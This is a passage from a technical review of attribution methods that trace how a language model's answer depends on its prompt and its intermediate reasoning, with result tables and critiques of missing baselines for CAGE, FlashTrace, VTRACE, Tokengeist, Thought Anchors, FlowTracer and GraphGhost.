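| Base method | Coverage, Math | Deletion area, MorehopQA | Deletion area, Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.582 → 0.580 | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 |
| Attention × IG | 0.406 → 0.399 | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 → 0.446 | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 |
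| ReAGent | 0.250 → 0.436 | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 |
| Perturbation | 0.230 → 0.425 | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 |

**Coverage** measures how many of the needed sentences receive a reasonable share of the credit. Across all four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The average gain was 87% for two base methods, ReAGent and perturbation, but only 9% for the other three.

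The coverage measure also favours evenly spread scores. It counts a needed sentence only if its share of the prompt credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even split. With three needed sentences, the range is 17% to 50%. In the example about pens, all three propagated scores fall in this range, so coverage is 1. The direct score gives p3 all the prompt credit. This is above the 50% limit, so coverage is 0 even though p3 is needed.

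In Walker and Ewetz's Math example, only the odd-numbered sentences are needed. If all the prompts follow this pattern, at most half of the sentences are distractors, and a score that gives every sentence the same weight would have perfect coverage. The best result in the experiment was 0.635. Propagation averages over many routes, which tends to even out the scores, so some of its gain may come from this evening out rather than from finding the right sentences.

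Deletion curves are stronger evidence, because giving every sentence the same score provides no useful order for removing them. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered 60 combinations of model, dataset and base method with two related measures each. One measure is the area under the curve, and the other adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the measured drops. The average gain was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets.

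Some of the improvements were tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts. The choice of base method often mattered more than propagation. On MorehopQA, direct scores from context length probing (0.249) did much better than propagated scores from integrated gradients (0.361).

The experiments lack a useful baseline that adds up each prompt sentence's direct scores over all the generated sentences, including the working. In the pens example, these sums would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so all three sentences would get credit without any propagation. CAGE may still be better when the model writes irrelevant working, because it gives more weight to the sentences that the answer used. But without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the links and how much from looking at more of the text.

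### How much depends on row scaling?

Walker and Ewetz repeated the MorehopQA test on 100 inputs with two looser versions of CAGE, one that clips negative scores but doesn't scale the rows, and another that uses the raw table. They conclude that loosening either rule consistently makes the results worse. Their deletion areas are less uniform than that:

| Model and base method | Direct | Clipped and scaled | Clipped only | Raw |
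|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

(The direct column uses clipped scores. With raw scores, the direct perturbation results were slightly worse, at 0.246 and 0.182.)

Row scaling matters a lot for perturbation scores. Without it, propagation did slightly worse than the direct score on the 14B model. For attention × IG, removing the scaling helped slightly on the 8B model and made no difference on the 14B model, where both versions scored 0.332. Clipping alone had little effect with either base method.

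The size of the scores is a likely reason for the difference. Perturbation scores are drops in log-probability and can be well above 1, so a walk's weight can grow with every hop. In one Facts example without scaling, Walker and Ewetz found that the propagated values grew so large that they hid the influence on the two target sentences. Scaling prevents this by keeping every entry of Y at or below 1. The improvement therefore doesn't show that each sentence passes on exactly as much influence as it receives.

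### Is one extra hop enough?

Running a base method on every generated token takes a lot of computation. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span at once by adding up the vectors of its tokens and measuring how much each earlier token contributes to the total. On a 5,000-token span, it took less than 20 seconds. The fastest baseline, information flow routes (IFR), which traces contributions through the layers one target token at a time, took more than 38 minutes.

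FlashTrace first attributes the answer to all earlier tokens. It then attributes the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it just received. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the input scores from successive passes, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of credit that stayed on reasoning tokens in the first two, the final scores are

w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + ...

The factors ρ track how much credit is still unexplained, so this is an undamped walk-sum over spans with a hop limit. The match is only approximate, because contributions to different reasoning tokens can cancel when their vectors are added. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues used only one recursive hop. If 90% of the credit stayed on reasoning tokens in each pass, the input would receive 10% in the first pass and 9% in the second, and the other 81% would never reach it. The ranking could still be good if the missing credit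 would have gone to the same tokens.

On 100 MorehopQA questions, FlashTrace had a deletion area of 0.128, compared with 0.146 for IFR. But recursion doesn't explain this improvement:

| Recursive hops | Deletion area |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.133 |

In Pan and colleagues' results, the versions of FlashTrace with one hop and without recursion perform almost equally well, although the paper says that the version without recursion performs poorly and that one hop significantly improves it. On the measure that also checks the sizes of the scores, one hop improved the result only from 0.209 to 0.205. The advantage over IFR must come mainly from the way FlashTrace treats spans.

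A slower comparison method gives better evidence for propagation. It applies IFR recursively to each reasoning token, without merging tokens into spans. This lowered IFR's deletion area from 0.146 to 0.116, which is also better than FlashTrace's, but it took 11.2 seconds per question instead of 0.72. Perhaps merging the tokens removes the detail that makes recursion useful.

The largest gains were on variable tracking, where the model must follow a chain such as "X1 = 5, X2 = X1". For chains of six assignments, FlashTrace placed 66% of the needed tokens in the top 10%, while the best baselines placed 20%. Yet its deletion area was almost the same as IFR's (0.122 against 0.125), possibly because removing any link breaks the chain, so a method that finds a single link can make the deletion curve fall early. Pan and colleagues report the effect of the number of hops only for MorehopQA, so we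 don't know how much of the gain on variable tracking came from recursion.

The baselines explain only the answer tokens, but the deletion test measures the probability of the whole generated text. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the test adds up the prompt's effects on every reasoning token as well as on the answer. A direct score summed over the whole response would match the test better.

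### Adding up every route between tokens

Yuan and colleagues make this comparison in their tests of VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. They measure the effect of image and text tokens on the complete response, and the version without propagation sums the direct scores over the same tokens. They then remove or restore tokens in order of score. Restoring the right tokens early makes the response's probability recover quickly, so a larger insertion area is better.

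| Version | Insertion area, image only | Insertion area, image and text | Deletion area, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No propagation | 0.578 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| No balancing of image and text scores | 0.631 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Removing propagation hurt the results far more than removing the balancing step, which rescales the image scores according to how much the response depends on the image as a whole. This supports using indirect routes even when the direct score covers all the generated text. But VTRACE's own direct score is a weak starting point. In the main comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, IFR had an average insertion area of about 0.54 for image and text together, well above 0.470.

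VTRACE also did better than all seven existing methods on each of six sets of visual questions. With image and text tokens ranked together, its average insertion area was 7.1% higher than the best existing method's, and its deletion area was 18.0% lower. FlashTrace, one of the seven, had an average insertion area of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for VTRACE.

The propagation step is an explicit Katz sum. For each pair of tokens, VTRACE measures how well the earlier token's vector aligns with the attention update at the later one, sets negative values to zero and averages over layers. It then divides the whole matrix by its largest entry to get Ŵ, and computes

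R = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Here γ is the damping parameter, which defaults to 1, and there is no hop limit. Yuan and colleagues put sources in rows, so their matrix is transposed relative to A.

Setting γ = 1 is equivalent to setting α = 1/m on the original weights, where m is the largest of them. This differs from α = 1 in CAGE because the rows here don't sum to 1. If m is 0.5, for example, dividing the weights by it doubles every direct edge and quadruples every two-hop walk. A single unusually strong edge therefore reduces the influence of long walks throughout the text.

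Yuan and colleagues varied γ and found that 1 worked best for VTRACE. When they applied the same sum to the edge weights from IFR, the best value was around 0.5, which confirms that a good value for one set of edge weights may not suit another. Their test comes closer to fitting α to interventions than Kim and Park's memory-saving test did, although Yuan and colleagues don't describe using separate prompts to choose γ.

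The final score of token r isn't simply its entry in R. VTRACE multiplies two factors:

(1 + In(r)) × Out(r)

Out(r) is the total weight of walks from r to the response, and In(r) is the total weight of walks that reach r from earlier tokens. Their product therefore counts walks that pass through r as well as walks that start at r.

This has a useful side effect that Yuan and colleagues don't mention. Suppose γ is 1 and every token draws on every earlier token with the same weight c. The walks between two tokens that are d positions apart have a total weight of c(1 + c)^(d−1), so Out alone favours early tokens. If c is 0.01, moving a token 1,000 positions earlier multiplies its score by about 21,000. But 1 + In(r) is (1 + c)^(r−1), and for a response token at position j, the product is

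(1 + c)^(r−1) × c(1 + c)^(j−r−1) = c(1 + c)^(j−2)

The score no longer depends on the position r, so all earlier tokens score the same. The second factor may be one reason adding up all routes works here, even though it failed badly for routes through layers. Real weights are unequal, so some bias probably remains, and there is no test of Out on its own.

Counting longer walks gives the image more of the credit for the answer. Its share was 0.7% with direct edges, 1.6% with walks of up to two hops, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all walks. In one example, an officer's cap was important evidence for the answer. The cap's image patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct score, 51st by the strongest route, and 2nd when VTRACE added up all routes. This is a single chosen example, but the order is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found, where the best route beat rollout and flow.

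FlashTrace gained nothing from extra hops, while VTRACE kept moving credit to the image after eight hops. The two methods count hops differently. A FlashTrace hop explains all the reasoning at once. In VTRACE, a hop goes from one token to another, often a close neighbour, so eight hops may cover only a sentence or two.

### Tracing an answer across a conversation

Agents also build on generated text when they call tools, restate the results and use those statements many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from their travel insurance. The promise relies on an earlier assistant turn about eligibility, which used the customer's stated health reason and a booking record. The assistant had found that record with a user ID given near the start. A direct score ranked the latest tool result highest,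 although that result confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance.

Tokengeist builds a graph whose nodes are conversation turns. It scores the sentences before the target, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and keeps the top three turns. It then repeats the process for each assistant turn it keeps, up to eight hops back, and stops at user and system messages. A tool result has no attention weights of its own, so Tokengeist links it to the assistant turn that called the tool.

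Tokengeist doesn't discount long routes or multiply weights along a walk. It returns the turns and links it finds, after removing any link that scores less than 0.85 times the strongest one at the same turn. Tang and colleagues call this threshold α, but it isn't a damping factor. The direct baseline uses the same procedure with a limit of one hop.

The tests used 493 target passages from ConFETTI and 3,099 from TauBench, two collections of conversations with tool-using assistants. Four open models supplied the attribution scores. Edge F1 measures how well the predicted links match a reference graph, and source recall is the share of original sources found. These are the average percentages when Tokengeist used plain averages of attention:

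| Method | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Source recall, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench | Source recall, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.4 | 33.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| Direct with tool links | 56.7 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Recursive | 70.3 | 91.9 | 52.5 | 86.9 |

Recursion raised Edge F1 by 23 to 44 points across models and datasets for this scorer and for AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. It also improved a scorer based on ablations, from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench. The fixed tool links account for over half of the Edge F1 gain on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench, but almost none of the gain in source recall on TauBench.

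Edge F1 exaggerates the weakness of direct scores, because a method limited to one hop can't return any of the deeper links. If the reference graph is a chain of four links, a perfect direct score finds one of them and makes no mistakes, which gives an F1 of 40%. For seven links, the maximum is 25%. The longest chains average 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, so the F1 values of 38.4% and 18.8% for direct scores may be fairly close to the best that one hop allows.

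Source recall is a fairer measure, since a direct method could rank a distant source first. But a chain of turns has more chances to include the source than a single turn. It would be useful to compare the chain with a direct method that returns the same number of turns.

Four GPT models annotated the targets to produce reference graphs. Tang and colleagues combined these graphs by majority vote, with humans deciding the 1.1% of targets on which no two models agreed sufficiently. High scores therefore show that Tokengeist matches a plausible account of where the information came from, but not that removing a source would change the answer.

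GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, so the attention weights there describe how a different model reads the text. To check whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues had two of the open models regenerate the assistant turns. Recursion still helped on targets whose chain of sources survived regeneration. With Llama on ConFETTI, it raised Edge F1 from 52.5 to 83.0.

### Why several short steps can beat one long one

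Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it doesn't need to use the original source again. The source's direct weight may then be no larger than that of an irrelevant sentence, which gets some attention because of its position or punctuation. But the model had to use the source to write the intermediate result, so the source's weight was probably much larger at that step.

Suppose the answer puts a weight of 0.01 on the source, 0.01 on an irrelevant sentence, and 0.5 on an intermediate step. That step puts a weight of 0.4 on the source and 0.01 on the irrelevant sentence. The source and the irrelevant sentence have the same direct score. With two-hop walks included, the source scores 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.21, which is 14 times the irrelevant sentence's score of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015.

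Tang and colleagues separated the number of links between source and answer from the distance in turns. These are the percentages of sources that they found with averaged attention:

| Links to source | Distance in turns | ConFETTI, direct | ConFETTI, recursive | TauBench, direct | TauBench, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 65.0 | 90.4 | 59.1 | 76.0 |
| 1 | 10 or more | 31.8 | 95.5 | 18.6 | 92.8 |
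| 2–3 | 1–4 | 29.9 | 91.4 | 21.0 | 66.7 |
| 2–3 | 10 or more | 16.4 | 91.4 | 3.7 | 91.2 |

Direct scores recover fewer sources when more links separate a source from the answer, and when the source appears many turns earlier. For nearby sources, going from one link to two or three reduces recovery by more than half. Moving a directly linked source ten or more turns away reduces it by about as much. Tang and colleagues argue that distance matters far less than the number of links, but their argument relies on nearby sources with four or more links, a group they consider too small to interpret.

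Recursion also helps find sources that link directly to the answer, perhaps because the search can reach them by a longer route after missing the direct link. This would also explain why errors build up more slowly than one might expect. If each link had a 65% chance of being found, independently of the others, a search would complete a two-link chain only 42% of the time. On ConFETTI, the recursive search found 91% of the sources that were two or three links away. Links between assistant turns may also be easier to find than links to the original sources.

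Keeping up to three links at each step, instead of only the strongest, raised Edge F1 only slightly, from 72.9% to 73.6% on a separate set of ConFETTI targets. The number of steps mattered more. Results stopped improving at about four steps on ConFETTI and eight on TauBench, close to the average depth of the reference graphs.

Propagated scores have this advantage only when the model wrote down something it later used. In Jin and colleagues' copying tasks, the model answered with a single token, so influence had no intermediate text to pass through, and one jump was usually enough. Written working can also make a propagated score inaccurate. The model attends heavily to nearby text even when that text contributes nothing to the answer, and the score then credits whatever part of the prompt the text came from.

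## Can propagated influence find the pivotal tokens in a reasoning chain?

So far, we have treated intermediate text mainly as a route from the prompt to the answer, but we can also ask which intermediate tokens are pivotal, meaning that the rest of the solution depends on them. Researchers want to know this to debug a model's reasoning and to train the model. A checker that grades only the final answer doesn't show which of several hundred tokens deserve credit.

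FlowTracer, a propagated method designed to find pivotal tokens, picks out tokens that affect the answer much more than random tokens do, and it also improves training. But its intervention test didn't include a direct score for comparison, and in most of the training results it is barely ahead of the best method based on direct attention.

### Direct measures of downstream attention

The simplest measure of a token's importance to later text is the average attention it receives from later tokens, taken over part of its column in the attention matrix. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, call this future attention influence. They average the attention maps of the heads that attend furthest back (for example, the top 30%), then take the mean attention each token receives from generated tokens 10 to 50 positions later. Skipping the nearest positions leaves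 out most of the attention a token receives from its own phrase.

They tested the score on 70 maths problems. At a high-scoring or low-scoring position, they forced the model to write one of its most likely candidate tokens and let it continue from there. The overlap in content words between the new and original continuations averaged 0.53 for high-scoring positions and 0.63 for low-scoring ones. The difference is not large, but it is consistent, as the high-scoring position had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

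The high-scoring tokens were mostly definitions, intermediate results and decision points. They often appeared at or just after a token that attended unusually far back (53% of the time, against 37% expected by chance). Li and colleagues think the model draws on earlier text as it starts a new phrase, then generates the token that later steps will rely on.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar measure to whole sentences. The study used 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences each. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences that did arithmetic.

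Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the difference was much smaller (49% against 53%). This is some evidence that receiver heads matter, but it doesn't test whether the sentences they attend to are pivotal.

### What makes a sentence pivotal?

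Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effects of sentences with two interventions. Attention suppression blocks all attention to one sentence without changing the text, then measures how the predicted probabilities change in each later sentence. They intend this to measure direct effects. Resampling has the model rewrite the solution 100 times from a given point, then compares the final answers when the sentence is kept with those when the model writes something different instead. This measures the total effect, since all the later text can change.

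In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. Then, in sentence 13, it suggested converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer of 19. Measured by resampling, sentence 13 was the most important in the solution. Reaching 19 this way also required the arithmetic that followed, but the model was likely to write that arithmetic once it had chosen the method.

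A token can be "pivotal" because later text uses its information, or because it marks a choice that could have gone differently. A token graph of one finished solution shows only how information was used, not what the model would otherwise have written, so even a perfect propagated score could miss an important choice.

The measures agree only weakly. A sentence's receiver-head attention correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences measured by resampling, and at 0.19 with its effect measured by suppression. The suppression and resampling effects for pairs of sentences correlated at 0.20 overall and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling is closer to a direct effect at short distances.

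If that is right, a walk-sum of the suppression effects should match the resampling effects better than the suppression effects alone do. This would be a good test of propagation, but *Thought Anchors* doesn't report it. The test would need some care because the walk-sum would count some indirect influence twice. Suppression keeps the text of intermediate tokens fixed but lets their internal states change, so its "direct" effects already include some of that influence.

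The suppression scores may also be too noisy to propagate. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) annotates which steps of a solution build on which earlier ones. On competition problems solved by the model QwQ-32B, suppression scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. But the annotations describe how the text reads, and the model may not have used the steps that way.

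Better edge weights can help without any propagation. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete each step and measure the change in the average log-probability of every later step. They then fit a linear model, but with one deletion at a time and no regularisation, its coefficients are just the measured changes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their scores did up to 15–30% better than attention suppression in perturbation tests, depending on the model.

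### Leaving out the dead ends

A token can receive a lot of attention from text that never contributes to the answer. *ReasoningFlow* found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in its annotated solutions had no chain of links to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A column average gives full weight to attention from such steps.

Reading the answer's row avoids this problem but can undervalue early steps. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) reports that inserting neutral filler between a key step and the answer lowered the answer's final-layer, pre-softmax attention score for that step by 19% in Qwen3-8B, but by only 3% in a larger Gemma model.

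Indirect influence can serve as a simple filter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) first selects the steps that influence the answer, directly or through other steps, and then ranks them. FlowTracer goes further and uses the strength of the routes to the answer in the ranking itself.

### How FlowTracer works

*How Does Reasoning Flow?*, which shares many authors with Li and colleagues' paper, introduces FlowTracer. The method averages attention over all heads in the middle third of the layers and links each token only to later ones. It then computes a score in three steps.

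**Potential.** Every answer token gets a potential h of 1. Working backwards, each earlier token j gets

h_j = Σ_i A[i,j] h_i

When the answer is a single token, this is the Katz recursion without damping, run backward from the answer, so h equals the answer's row of the walk-sum matrix. In the four-token example, h is 0.6 for g, 0.64 for p1 and 0.36 for p2.

**Reweighting.** FlowTracer then replaces each edge weight with the share of token j's potential that passes through token i:

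A[i,j] h_i / h_j

By the definition of h_j, the shares leaving each token sum to 1. A token with no route to the answer has a potential of zero, so no flow enters it. The procedure resembles the Doob h-transform, which probability theorists use to condition a random process on reaching a target. The shares in the example are:

| | to g | to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.84 | 0.1 / 0.64 = 0.16 |
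| p2 | 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 0.17 | 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83 |
| g | – | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |

**Forward flow.** One unit of flow enters the graph, divided equally among the question tokens, and splits according to these shares on its way to the answer. With 0.5 entering at each of p1 and p2, the flow through g is 0.5 × 0.844 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.505. The other 0.495 goes directly to the answer.

The final score adds a token's inflow and outflow. Since these are equal, this only doubles the flow and leaves the ranking unchanged.

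Equal injection gives p1 and p2 half of the flow each, which discards the difference between their potentials of 0.64 and 0.36. (In a real prompt, question tokens also attend to each other, so later ones can pick up extra flow after this equal start.) FlowTracer is therefore suitable only for ranking intermediate tokens. We should use h itself to rank the prompt tokens.

It can distort the ranking of intermediate tokens too. Suppose the answer draws on question token p with weight 0.99 and on a generated comma with weight 0.01, and the comma draws only on another question token, q. Half of the flow enters at q and has to pass through the comma, so the comma's flow is 0.5, although it accounts for only 1% of the answer's weight. Injecting flow in proportion to h would reduce the comma's flow to 0.01. In the four-token example, the same change would give g a flow of 0.6, equal to its potential.

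The paper argues that making each token's outflow sum to 1 removes bias from the graph's shape, but some position bias can remain. If every token spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, a generated token at position k would carry 1/k of the flow. The token at position 100 would then score ten times as high as the one at position 1,000.

### Does blocking high-flow tokens change the answer?

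The team tested FlowTracer on 500 GSM8K problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They cut off each solution at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the tokens before the cut, and had the model write the rest again.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

In one problem, Julie has read 36 pages of a 120-page book and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. With the high-flow tokens blocked, the model lost track of its earlier results and answered 120. With the low-flow tokens blocked, it reached the correct answer, 42, by slightly different steps.

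The large gap between high-flow and low-flow tokens shows that the ranking is informative about what the model relies on. But the test doesn't include a direct-edge baseline, so we can't tell whether tracing routes helped. The natural comparison would be the column sums of the same attention matrix, since they measure the attention that blocking removes. Testing h alone would also show whether the reweighting and forward flow improve on an ordinary Katz score.

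Changes in correctness are easier to interpret than changes in the answer. The two columns differ by 31 percentage points for high-flow tokens, presumably mostly because one wrong answer replaced another. The original solutions were also sampled with some randomness. If the new endings were too, some answers would have changed even with nothing blocked, and the paper doesn't report how many.

### Gains in reinforcement learning

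The team mainly uses FlowTracer for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each question and a checker marks the final answers. Every token in a solution then gets the same credit, based on how that solution did compared with the others. FlowTracer multiplies the credit by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. This lengthens each training step by only 2–4.5%.

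Li and colleagues had already tried the same idea with direct attention. They gave extra credit to tokens that receive a lot of later attention, to tokens where the look-back distance changes sharply, or to a combination of the two. Both papers report the same results for plain GRPO, so we can compare their percentages. The three maths columns are averages over five benchmarks, with the maximum length in tokens:

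| Tokens given extra credit | Maths, 4B model, 1K | Maths, 8B model, 1K | Maths, 4B model, 8K | Countdown puzzle | CrossThinkQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| Attention received | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 60.4 | 49.6 |
| Change in look-back distance | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 50.0 |
| Combination | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 63.1 | 50.1 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 50.2 |

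FlowTracer improved on GRPO in every column, by up to 10.6 points on the Countdown puzzle. It also raised the average maths score on two Llama models, from 7.7 to 9.1 and from 4.8 to 5.9.

But most of this gain doesn't require propagation. The combined direct method is within 0.2 points of FlowTracer in four of the five columns. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* doesn't use this combination as a baseline. Its "attention" baseline has almost the same results as the look-back method on maths, and the same results as the attention-received method on the other two tasks. FlowTracer leads that baseline by 0.8 to 2.1 points on the maths columns.

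The exception is the 4B model with longer solutions, where FlowTracer scores 1.3 points higher than the combination. Propagation may help more there because longer solutions have more intermediate steps and dead ends. But this is a single comparison, and the tables don't give margins of error.

Much of the gain also depends on how many tokens get extra credit. For the 8B model, the average was 40.1 when the top 20% of tokens got it, 43.4 for the top 40% and 40.2 for the top 60%. Giving it to the bottom 40% instead lowered the average to 37.8, below plain GRPO, so the ranking does matter.

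The order of the flow scores was much more useful than their sizes. Multiplying each token's credit by its raw flow reduced the 4B model's average to 28.7, well below GRPO's 37.1, because the few tokens that carry most of the flow dominated training.

### Why do punctuation and newlines score highest?

FlowTracer's top tokens are mostly punctuation, newlines, repeated variable names and operators, while nouns and verbs tend to score low. In contrast, an ablation-style score in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) picked out numbers in a GSM8K maths solution, namely the $4, the 30 and the final $120, though this is only one example.

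The delimiters also account for most of FlowTracer's training gain. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters raised the 4B model's maths average from 37.1 to 38.8. High-flow content words alone raised it to 37.6, and the full set to 39.4.

One possible reason is that models store summaries at these positions. Under a causal mask, the full stop is the first token that can attend to the whole sentence. Later tokens could then attend to the summary there instead of to each word.

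Other experiments support this. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered accuracy, especially on a task that requires finding facts in a long text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), researchers set tokens' internal states to zero in GPT-2. In layer 4 and the last five layers, GPT-2 performed well when they kept only the question mark's state and poorly when they zeroed only that state.

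Another reason could be that attention weights exaggerate the importance of delimiters, as they did for BERT's separator tokens. FlowTracer doesn't correct the weights for vector length. In one of its examples, flow passes from earlier occurrences of "the" into another "the" and on to later text. That word might really be storing information, but the model might also just tend to attend to matching words.

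Propagation can strengthen either pattern. A token gets a high flow only if it has both strong input from the question and strong routes to the answer. A delimiter that draws on many words and receives attention from many others has both. Equal injection may add to this by sending flow from unimportant question tokens through whatever weak routes they have.

The blocking test doesn't settle which explanation is right, because blocking a full stop could either remove a stored summary or disrupt the model by removing a token that its heads normally attend to. Comparing high-flow with low-flow delimiters would help, because the tokens would be of the same type. The training results lack a baseline that gives extra credit to delimiters regardless of their flow. If that baseline worked as well, the gain would come from the token type rather than the graph.

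### GraphGhost and tokens that trigger reasoning steps

*GraphGhost* applies PageRank to a graph of internal features, but its top-ranked tokens are also mostly punctuation and function words. The method traces the final answer back to the features and tokens that contributed to it. It then does the same for each generated token it finds, until it reaches the question.

To find patterns that recur across problems, the researchers merge the graphs for a whole dataset. Each node in the merged graph is a type of token at one layer, such as "the" at layer 20, and each edge weight is a sum over all the problems. They use PageRank to look for nodes that trigger expressions such as "So" and "Wait", which often begin a new reasoning step. To let scores pass from the outputs back to the features behind them, they reverse the edges into the output layer.

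They then muted the top nodes one at a time by setting them to zero, and used another language model to judge whether the output had changed. The table shows the average share of outputs that changed:

| Model | PageRank 1–10 | PageRank 11–20 | Largest effect in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% |

Higher-ranked nodes had larger effects on average, though only slightly larger in Llama. In one example, muting the full stop at layer 25 changed a wrong answer of 19 crayons to the correct 17, because the model began a new step with "So". But muting "the" at layer 20 made the model switch partly to Chinese, so an important node doesn't necessarily control reasoning.

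The largest effect in each model came from the space token at the last layer. Zeroing part of the last layer's output can directly damage the next-token prediction. Common tokens also have an advantage in this test because their edge weights add up over more occurrences, which can raise their PageRank, and because muting them changes the model at more points in the text. The results include no comparison with equally common tokens at the same layers, or with a ranking by direct edges.

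*GraphGhost* compares its graphs for individual problems with direct attention by keeping only the tokens each method selects and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. The graphs did better than summed final-layer attention, which did about as badly as random selection on maths problems. But the two methods differ in their edge weights as well as their number of hops, so either could explain the improvement.
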